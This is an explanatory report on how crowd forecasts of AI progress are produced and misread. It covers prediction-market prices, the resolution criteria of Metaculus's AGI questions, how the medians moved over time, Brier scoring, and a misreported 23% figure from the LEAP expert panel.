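# How non-expert audiences interpret and use crowd-sourced forecasts of AI progress

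## How crowd forecasts of AI are made and what their numbers mean

A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions or bets into a single number or a spread of probabilities. Crowd forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions ranging from which company will top a ranking next month to what year artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means, roughly, AI as capable as people across most mental work, though each forecast defines it differently. The numbers come from betting exchanges, websites that score people's predictions, and panels whose organisers pick the participants. Journalists, officials, voters and people choosing careers read them, mostly without seeing the exact question or knowing who answered it.

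### Markets, platforms and panels

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Polymarket and the federally regulated US exchange Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses play money, so its traders risk little more than their reputation on the site. Observers infer the event's probability from the contract's price, and traders don't have to state one themselves.

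On a forecasting platform, people state probabilities directly. The most important such platform for AI is Metaculus, where anyone can sign up. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters stake no money and are motivated by leaderboard places, tournament prizes and the satisfaction of being right. The crowd is therefore self-selected, made up of people who find a question interesting enough to answer.

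The Forecasting Research Institute chooses who takes part in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey it began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whom the institute counts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and to 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which are contests or studies in which everyone forecasts the same questions and the organisers score the answers. The term "superforecaster" dates back to a four-year competition that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, recount how the psychologists Philip Tetlock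 and Barbara Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers in that competition and put them in teams. Those volunteers earned the title by forecasting geopolitics and economics, not AI.

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts spent months forecasting threats to humanity and arguing about them. The two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A single figure for everyone in such a tournament can therefore fall between the two groups' forecasts and match the opinion of neither.

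### One question, from wording to payment

"Will AI soon write popular fiction?" is too vague to settle, so a question writer might instead ask, "Will a novel written by AI appear on the New York Times fiction bestseller list before 1 January 2029?" The writer must also specify how much of the text the AI must have produced, whose account counts as proof, and what happens if the newspaper drops the list. These details go into the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a forecasting question is settled. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and on its site they override a question's explanatory background if the two conflict.

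Suppose the criteria require AI to have written at least 90% of the published text, as confirmed by a public statement from the publisher. In November 2028 a novel reaches the list, and the publisher announces that an AI system drafted all of it and a human editor then rewrote a third. The question will resolve No unless another book qualifies before the deadline, although many newspaper readers would say that an AI had written a bestseller. Criteria can also be easier to meet than the headline suggests. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to define "reaching AGI" as something checkable, which usually means something narrower and easier, and that this probably makes market dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

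On Metaculus, only administrators can decide a question's outcome. They may declare the question ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if events have overturned an assumption behind it. Nobody receives a score in either case. Manifold leaves more to the person who wrote the question. One Manifold question, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, stipulated that if no clear result came in, the market would settle at the writer's own degree of confidence that an AI could have done it, so traders were partly forecasting that person's opinion of AI.

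An exchange could offer a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if the novel appears and a "No" contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. One buyer might pay 70 cents for Yes and another 30 cents for No, the same figures that Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* uses for an imaginary product launch. Whoever is right collects the dollar, and the other buyer gets nothing. A Yes contract is worth 80 cents on average to someone who thinks the chance is 80%, so buying it at 70 brings an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% values the No contract at 40 cents and can buy it for 30. The price of Yes rises when people buy Yes and falls when they buy No, and it settles when the two balance. The exchange's website or a journalist then reports the 70-cent price as "70%".

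A market price can roughly be read as a probability, but fees and time distort it. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who strongly favours such markets, gives the example of money tied up for years in a bet on AGI while the stock market pays about 5% a year. At that rate, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest. Prices are also less reliable in a thin market, where there is so little money that a small trade can move the price. Alexander once spent 200 units of play money to push a baseless Manifold question, on whether the site's founder would face a felony charge, from 5% to 95%. Other traders returned it to 5% within the hour. The quick correction is a point in the market's favour, but a reader who checked just before it would have seen a badly wrong forecast.

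Kalshi's beginner's guide, *How to Read Probabilities*, sensibly warns that a 90-cent price does not guarantee the outcome. It also claims that risk changes far more when a price rises from 20 to 30 cents than when it rises from 70 to 80. This is true of a Yes buyer's stake, which rises by half in the first case and by a seventh in the second. But it is wrong as a statement about the forecast, because when Yes rises from 70 to 80 cents, No falls from 30 to 20, which is the same size as a move from 20 to 30.

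### From many forecasts to one figure

Metaculus calls its headline figure the Community Prediction. It is the median, or middle value, of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. The site's help page gives a simplified example with three imaginary forecasters and no weighting. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the figure starts at 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and it drops to 60%. Then Bailey withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The figure has fallen by 20 points even though none of the three has changed their mind. The site also withdraws forecasts automatically. By default, it drops a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms it.

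Extreme answers have little effect on the median. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median of the three forecasts would still have been 60%, while the average would have fallen from 53% to 47%. This keeps a few outlandish forecasts from distorting the figure, but it also hides how much people disagree. Experts in LEAP disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The median forecast may not resemble what most of the experts predicted.

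Combining forecasts helps because separate people tend to make separate mistakes. Suppose 100 people guess the score that the best AI system will reach on some test a year from now, and each guess misses by about 20 points, some high and some low, for unrelated reasons. The misses largely cancel, and the average of the guesses will typically be off by only 20/√100, or 2 points. But suppose that everyone has also studied the same chart and carried the same trend too far, which adds 10 points to every guess. The typical error of the average is now

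$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}}$$

where *b* is the error that everyone shares (10), *s* is the size of the individual errors (20) and *N* is the number of people. For 100 people this comes to 10.2 points. For 10,000 people it comes to 10.0. The extra 9,900 have bought almost nothing, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody makes.

Metaculus says on its help page that errors balance out provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. This condition is a serious concern for AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the people who forecast AI on these sites are disproportionately certain kinds of technologist, and people with similar backgrounds read similar things. Forecasters can also copy one another. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones. A prediction market can't do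 this because nobody can trade without seeing a price.

### When the forecast is a date

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach some stage of development. Headlines tend to report a single year, but the full forecast is usually a curve that gives each year a probability. Adding up the probabilities through a given year gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. This total may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen. Here is an invented forecast from someone who thinks an AI milestone will be reached this century or not at all.

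| Period | Chance in each single year | Chance it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 3% | 4% |
| 2029 | 5% | 9% |
| 2030 | 6% | 15% |
| 2031 | 5% | 20% |
| 2032–2036 | 2% | 30% |
| 2037–2056 | 1% | 50% |
| 2057–2100 | about 0.7% | 80% |
| Never | – | (the remaining 20%) |

The modal year, the single year that the forecast treats as most likely, is 2030. It is most likely only in the sense that every other year is less so: its own chance is 6%, and the odds are 85 to 15 that 2030 will end without the milestone. The median year, by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2056. And there is one chance in five that it never happens. A journalist could write "most likely in 2030", or "even odds by 2056", or "may never happen", and each would be an accurate report of the same table. (An average date is not available at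 all, since there is no way to average in "never".)

Metaculus displays such forecasts both as a curve of relative likelihood that peaks at the mode and as a cumulative curve that rises from left to right. It also marks the years by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%. In the invented forecast, those years are 2034 and 2093. That range of almost sixty years gives a much better idea of what the forecaster knows than any single year can.

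Organisers can also split the question in two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a 2026 round of LEAP in which panelists first gave the probability that a milestone would happen before 2100, and then the year, assuming it did happen by then. The second answer is a conditional forecast, meaning it holds only if a stated condition is met. For the invented table, the forecaster would answer "80%" and then "2046", because the curve reaches 40%, half of 80%, by 2046. The same beliefs give 2056 when the chance of "never" is included, so an article that prints 2046 without the condition makes the forecast look a decade earlier.

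In a panel forecast, "median" often refers both to each member's own median year and to the middle one of those years, which the organisers report. If three members have medians of 2032, 2050 and 2110, the published year is 2050, which is 18 years later than one member's median and 60 years earlier than another's.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance occur. Metaculus says its Community Prediction is well calibrated across its resolved questions. Checking this takes many forecasts because calibration depends on how often events occur across a whole batch. If every event in a batch of 70% forecasts occurred, the batch would be badly calibrated.

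The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. If seven out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one 70% scores 0.09 on the seven and 0.49 on the three, for an average of 0.21. Someone who said 50% every time, which takes no knowledge, gets 0.25. A forecaster who was certain all ten would happen gets 0.30, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time. Skill includes both calibration and the ability to tell which events will happen. The forecaster who said 70% was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which three events would fail. Someone who gave 90% to the seven and 10% to the three would have scored 0.01.

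Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions were, so this one can't be compared with a score from a different set of questions.

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. When a 70% forecast is correct, the event still fails to happen three times in ten. Such a failure is only weak evidence against the forecast, since a 50% forecast gives it a probability less than twice as high. Failure after a 99% forecast is much stronger evidence. Metaculus ranks its users with a different formula, a logarithmic one, and an example in its *Scores FAQ* shows how judging by one result can mislead. A user believes that an event has an 80% chance. Answering 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, an expected gain of 28. Answering 99% earns 99 points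 or loses 564, an expected loss of 34. Yet the 99% answer scores higher whenever the event happens, which is four times out of five if the user's belief is right.

This makes long-range AI forecasts hard to judge. AGI can arrive only once under any one definition, so nobody can take a set of AGI forecasts and count how many came true. Forecasters have to build their reputations on other, mostly shorter-range questions, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on those questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

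### Who reads the numbers

The companies and institutes behind these forecasts want outsiders to read them. Metaculus addresses journalists, policymakers and corporations. In its beginners' guide, Kalshi tells people who don't trade that they needn't work out a probability themselves and "can just reference the Kalshi prices". Fidelity, the investment firm, explains prediction markets to its ordinary customers. LEAP's organisers publish their results in a newsletter as well as in long reports.

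Many readers get the figures at second or third hand. Sarma and colleagues, who write for a think tank and mainly address US government policymakers, base part of their account of how prediction markets on AGI have moved on a review by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. An official who reads their account is getting traders' prices through two intermediaries, and either can leave out the resolution criteria or how widely the forecast is spread.

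No known study has directly tested how lay people understand crowd forecasts of AI, and the closest experiments concern elections and weather. There is better evidence about which forecasts get cited. Metaculus says its question about when AGI will arrive is one of its most cited.

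## The Metaculus questions on artificial general intelligence

The dates people most often quote as the crowd's forecast of AGI come from two Metaculus questions. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened in January 2020. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) followed that August as a harder version, with only the word "weakly" dropped from the title.

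Neither question's title now mentions AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that in February 2021 the older question still used the term "first AGI" for whatever would pass its tests, and added that passing them would be easier than being "fully human level intelligent". By 2023, the question's text used the plainer phrase "AI system". Many people who cite the question still use the old label.

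### Four tests for a "weakly general" system

The older question requires a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to pick out the machine. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award offered in a chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that take common sense to understand. In "The jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", a reader knows at once that "it" means the jug.
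- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game rarely awards points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback.

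The system must also be "unified" enough to explain its SAT answers or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. (The article turned the 75th percentile into "75% SAT performance", which is a different thing.)

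That count is generous. Current models can handle the mathematics, but at least one version of the criteria also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish enough for anyone to check. The Winograd item specifies a robust version, so a good score on the original puzzles wouldn't be enough. The Turing test is contentious. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, ranks it as the hardest of the four because it alone is adversarial. A judge can also expose a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since it tends to reply with a stiff lecture that few people would write. A developer could perhaps train a model not to do this, but the question resolves only when somebody has a system that passes.

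No company's revenue depends on exploring 24 rooms of a 1984 video game, so the resolution date may also depend partly on whether anyone tries to get an AI system to do it.

### A long conversation and a model car

Barnett's question has a stricter Turing test and three new items. It requires one system that can:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which, as Manifold's copy of the question also specifies, the participants can send text, images and audio. The judges are supposed to ask questions that will expose the machine.
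- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and instructions that a person could read.
- Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects and is usually called MMLU.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one attempt at each.

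The question can be settled by a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett picks.

Leading models already average over 90% on the exam, though their scores in some subjects could still be below 75%. The programming problems date from 2021 and are easy compared with what models now solve. No AI system is known to have publicly passed the Turing test or completed the model car task. The question was still open in early December 2026.

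Robotics is moving quickly, however. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models had to make a four-legged robot carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them, and people working with AI help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, took under ten minutes to do every task except repositioning a ball, which it failed. Fitting small parts onto a model car requires much finer handling than moving a ball. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, including an arm, to find out whether the models' other strengths carry over to physical work, and Barnett's question depends heavily on whether they do.

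### How the medians moved

Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus median for the harder AGI question at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Most of that change happened in one short period. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article in The Decoder, reported that the median for the same question had dropped from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, and attributed the drop to advances in language models.

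The table gives the medians for both questions, with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile in brackets where available.

| When | "Weakly general" | "General" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder; Sarma and colleagues |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
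| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Anthony |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Since 2023, the harder question's median has moved later and then earlier again, and it is now only 18 months earlier than it was then. The easier question's median has moved 20 months later over roughly the same period. When it opened, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited a median of 18 October 2025 for the easier question, but that date passed with the Metaculus question still open. One such miss is weak evidence that the crowd forecasts badly, but anyone who had read the date as a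 prediction would have been disappointed.

A median given to the exact day also looks far more precise than it is. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the harder question spanned eight and a half years. A student using it to choose a degree would have to allow for a one-in-four chance that the system arrives before April 2028, and the same chance that it hasn't arrived by late 2036.

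### What people took the dates to mean

A climate report stated that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. The date matches the older question's median in early 2022. But a system could meet that question's mathematics requirement even if a quarter of SAT takers outscored it, and the other three requirements cover a chat, some sentence puzzles and a video game. When a reader asked how the claim followed from the question's wording, the author replied that they had thought this was what AGI meant, and asked whether to change the claim. The author had taken the definition from the question's label instead of its rules, which is an easy mistake when the label is a familiar term.

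The Decoder's journalist had evidently looked at the criteria but misstated them. The question requires four tasks that a typical graduate would find easy. The article says a weakly general AI should be able to perform *all* the tasks that a typical graduate can easily perform, and gives the SAT and the video game as examples. That much broader requirement would include booking a dentist's appointment and looking after a toddler. The article also says the robot in the harder question must assemble "a car", without mentioning that the car is a scale model. Its headline presents even odds of an announcement by January 2026 as a definite prediction of "human-like AI by 2026".

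Academics can make a subtler version of the mistake. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes about the future of AI. Of these, 28.4% expected computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, which the paper calls AGI. Its introduction cites a Metaculus median of 2031 for "AGI achievement", calls the date surprisingly near, and contrasts it with more conservative academic predictions. It then warns that regulation could suffer if experts and the public expect advanced AI at very different times.

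The warning is reasonable, but the Metaculus date is a poor measure for it, because a machine could pass Barnett's four tests and still be unable to nurse a patient or rewire a house. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between 2031 and the Swedish respondents' expectations, which were mostly more than 20 years away. Definitions can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

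The same problem affects charts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots Metaculus next to individual researchers' forecasts of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It describes the shared definition as "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers. The definition is also a stretch for Metaculus, because Barnett's criteria are too demanding in one way and too lenient in another. They require a robot, which cognitive work doesn't need, but they include no job that takes longer than a couple of hours of conversation or building a model kit.

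### A crowd that gets called a panel

Other writers misdescribe the forecasters. An article on when experts expect human-level AI reported that experts, on the whole, thought it likely within their lifetime, and it listed Metaculus among its evidence. A critic objected that anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The article's author agreed that most Metaculus forecasters are not experts in the subject and proposed a footnote to say so, but defended including the site because of its track record. The critic reasonably wanted the correction in the main text, since readers who skipped the footnote would still think the forecasters were experts.

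TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) opens with a "median expert estimate" that has fallen to 2033, but takes its numbers from Metaculus and its nearly 2,000 contributors. Some of them are experts, but nobody selected them for expertise, and Metaculus doesn't publish the date as an expert estimate.

Part of the confusion may start on the Metaculus site. The older question's background text cites surveys of AI researchers on "high-level machine intelligence", notes that it would be nice to tighten their wide ranges, and then introduces the question for the Metaculus community. The community is a different group of people answering a narrower question, but a casual reader could easily conclude that it is answering the researchers' question more precisely.

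The site also lets users list and vote on factors that could bring the date forward or push it back. In October 2025, the top factors on the older question included an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes. Readers are unlikely to mistake this for the work of an expert panel, though it isn't evidence of how carefully people forecast.

### Whether forecasters answer the question as written

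This assumes that forecasters read the criteria, and people who follow these questions disagree about how many do. Some think that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's rules depart from its intent, so the exact wording affects their forecasts. There is some sign of this on Manifold, where a trader bet 500 units of play money against weak AGI by the end of 2025, citing the Atari game and the "unified" requirement.

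The opposing view is that many forecasters go by their general feeling about AGI. When the medians stood at 2027 and 2032, one critic argued that anyone who had taken the clauses on the Turing test and SAT exams seriously should have given later dates. Chatbots that refuse awkward requests will fail an adversarial Turing test, the critic said, and hardly any leading model will have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. The reply was that the tasks in both questions are all short, so someone could think that AI was decades from replacing office workers and still expect it to pass these tests within a few years.

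No known survey has asked the forecasters whether they were predicting when the written criteria would be met or when AGI as they understand it would arrive. The median is hard to use either way. If they follow the criteria, it is a forecast of when AI will pass a particular set of tests, and readers who want to know about jobs or dangers must work out for themselves what passing those tests would mean. If they follow their own ideas of AGI, the median combines forecasts of hundreds of different events that no one has written down.

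A mixture of interpretations is worse still, because the median can then move when nobody has changed their mind about AI. If three of five forecasters follow the question's criteria and answer 2028, 2029 and 2030, while the other two imagine a more capable system and answer 2040 and 2045, the median is 2030. If the forecaster who answered 2030 also starts imagining the more capable system and changes their answer to 2042, the median moves to 2040.

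Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* shows a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that resolves Barnett's question to be AGI. Only seven people had traded on it, so the figure is weak evidence as a forecast, but it shows that some people who read the resolution criteria share the worry.

### What the numbers are still good for

The first reason to still pay attention to these forecasts is the platform's record. In one user's tally of resolved questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.145 a year before resolution, much better than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. But it scored worse on AI questions, and the tally had only eight questions of any kind with forecasts made five years ahead. The average score on those eight was 0.278.

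When the research group Epoch AI combined various judgement-based timelines, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23. This was more than it gave AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, but less than it gave Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters.

A better argument is that a change in one question's forecast can be informative even if the date it gives is doubtful. If the criteria are too easy by the same amount each year, a large shift still suggests that people have learned something. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from expert surveys and models of computing power have also moved earlier, and they trust the direction more than any particular date.

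This works only if the same sort of people keep answering the same question, and in the early years they didn't. The Decoder reported that the older question's crowd had grown from about 20 forecasters to 747 by 2023, so anyone who cites the drop from 2050 to 2026 is comparing a small group's forecast with a much larger group's. Metaculus also keeps old forecasts, by default until a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed. For Barnett's question, which doesn't close until December 2199, that is almost 18 years. If someone made a forecast in 2024 and never updated it, it would stay in the pool until about 2042, though with less and less weight.

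The recent movement is easier to interpret. The median on Barnett's question moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026, but the number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900, so newcomers can't explain much of the change. More likely, many people returned to the question and decided that AI would pass the four tests, or become AGI as they imagine it, sooner than they had thought.

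## The expert panel's 23% chance of rapid progress

Unlike Metaculus, LEAP has a panel of selected experts, but its organisers misreported one of its most prominent results. In the first LEAP report, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But they had asked what percentage of the panel would pick "rapid" in a vote at the end of 2030, not how likely that scenario was.

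### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, researchers at think tanks, and people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Twelve people from the *TIME* lists joined. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and about a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

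The people who answered differed somewhat from those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

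The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. Most of the 1,400 or so members of the public had already worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted weeks, so they are probably more careful than most people who see LEAP's numbers. Weighting their answers by age, income, education and party makes the group resemble the US population in those respects, but doesn't correct for how carefully they read.

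### Three versions of 2030

The question offered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. Here are some of their details.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
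| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home, as fast as most people | Do this anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Respondents had to consider what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone was using it. They also had to judge each scenario as a whole, although progress could easily be rapid in one row of the table and slow in another. One expert expected the rapid scenario in most areas but something closer to the moderate one in robotics. If 2030 turns out that way, a panelist could reasonably vote for either scenario.

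The institute plans to settle the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches AI's progress. If 30% choose "rapid", the right answer will have been 30%.

### Belief, verdict and vote share

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site linked to the movement, noticed that the report's wording didn't match the question. A pseudonymous writer there, titotal, then took up the case with the institute and published an analysis that separates three things a forecaster could be estimating:

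- the chance that progress will be rapid, which is what the report's text gave;
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, which is how titotal reads a footnote in the report;
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", which is what the survey asked for.

A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The expected vote share and the probability of winning are not interchangeable, and neither indicates whether the candidate would govern well.

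The gap between a belief about the world and a belief about the panel's verdict is easy to underestimate. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster also thinks the panel will mostly choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress has been rapid, and 20% of the time if it hasn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

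So this person should answer 36%, even though they believe the chance of rapid progress is 23%. The answer can exceed their belief even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28%, because progress is much more likely not to be rapid, which gives the panel more chances to say "rapid" wrongly than to miss rapid progress.

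The best answer for the vote share also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose the same forecaster expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not (these are rounded versions of titotal's numbers). If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, which is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 20%, because raising it by a point would bring it closer to the truth in 23% of cases and further away in the other 77%.

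According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 35% would be the best answer. This is an odd forecast because the person giving it expects the vote to be either 85% or 20%.

A reader of the report has to work backward from the published 23% to what an expert believed. An expert who expects that same 85–20 split, and answers 23% under squared error, must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 5%. But if they expect a panel that is reluctant to call progress rapid, with 60% choosing it when it is true and 5% when it isn't, then an answer of 23% implies a belief of about 33%. The survey didn't ask experts what split they expected, so their beliefs can be recovered only in special cases, such as when an expert expects the whole panel to agree and be right, and the scoring uses squared error.

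The 23% is also an average across experts who disagreed. The median expert answered 20%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 10% to 30%. Superforecasters averaged 14% and the public 26%.

### What the respondents thought they were answering

All this assumes that people answered the question they were asked, but David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted in a forum comment that he had misread it. As titotal points out, he is unlikely to have been the only one. The question is three and a half pages long, most of it scenarios, and nothing at the end reminds respondents what to estimate.

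The explanations that Murphy and colleagues print suggest the same thing. One respondent wrote, "I expect a roughly ~35% chance of AGI by EOY 2030." Another said that the rapid scenario essentially describes AGI and gave 2030 as their median date for it. Both respondents state their beliefs about AI, and neither mentions how a few hundred colleagues would vote. The respondents may have considered this without writing it down, but it seems more likely that many did not.

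Some members of the public probably did too. Public participants spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, which usually had five or six questions, or about five minutes a question. Reading the roughly one thousand words of this question would take about four minutes. That leaves about a minute to work out what a panel of experts might conclude in five years, and no reason to expect anyone to work out the best answer under squared error. Even the experts had trouble with another LEAP question, about AI in school classrooms, which the institute dropped because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

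This also makes comparisons between the groups doubtful. The public's 26% was one of the few results in which they seemed to expect faster progress than the experts, whereas on most LEAP questions they expected slower progress. They may think rapid progress is more likely. But someone who thinks experts are too excited about AI could predict a high vote share for rapid progress while privately expecting little progress, and someone with no idea how experts will vote might give each scenario about a third.

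Mathers's admission is a single case, and no known study counts how many panelists made the same mistake. It is also evidence about people answering an AI forecasting question, not about people reading the result. Still, he made the mistake with the full question in front of him and a record of unusual skill at forecasting. Readers of the original report's summary saw "a 23% chance" and had no reason to suspect that the panel had been asked anything else. Those who checked the footnote would have found another wrong description.

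### The institute's defence

The institute corrected the sentence in the report and its announcement post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI's progress best matches the rapid scenario. But the institute's researchers defended the question itself, and titotal sets out their reasons fairly.

They argued, first, that they need questions they can score. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but nobody can dispute a count of votes. Without an agreed outcome, the institute couldn't find out which forecasters are accurate or reward them for it. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the simpler question. LEAP already has a question that it will never score, about how AI's impact will compare with that of electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

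Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that asking people to forecast the panel's answers can be more useful than asking for their own opinions. For example, a stubborn expert called Bob might say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is worthless, but he may still be able to predict his colleagues' answers, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. A commenter added that researchers often ask people about others because respondents may answer more honestly than when asked about themselves.

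One number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. If he gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think, in titotal's words, that "the panel are monkeys who answer randomly".

Lastly, Karger argued that the error does little damage to the report, which has several pieces of evidence for each of its five main findings. The question was one of 18, and titotal accepts that the rest of the report doesn't depend on it. The question matters most to the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, but the report also supports this finding with forecasts about white-collar jobs and a mathematics question.

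Even the flawed number gives that finding some support. Under squared error, a person who thought rapid progress more likely than not would answer 23% only if they expected fewer than 46% of the panel to call it rapid once it had happened. That is possible, but it would be a strange expectation of experts. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the typical respondent didn't expect rapid progress by 2030. But the survey doesn't give us the exact probability, which is the part people quote.

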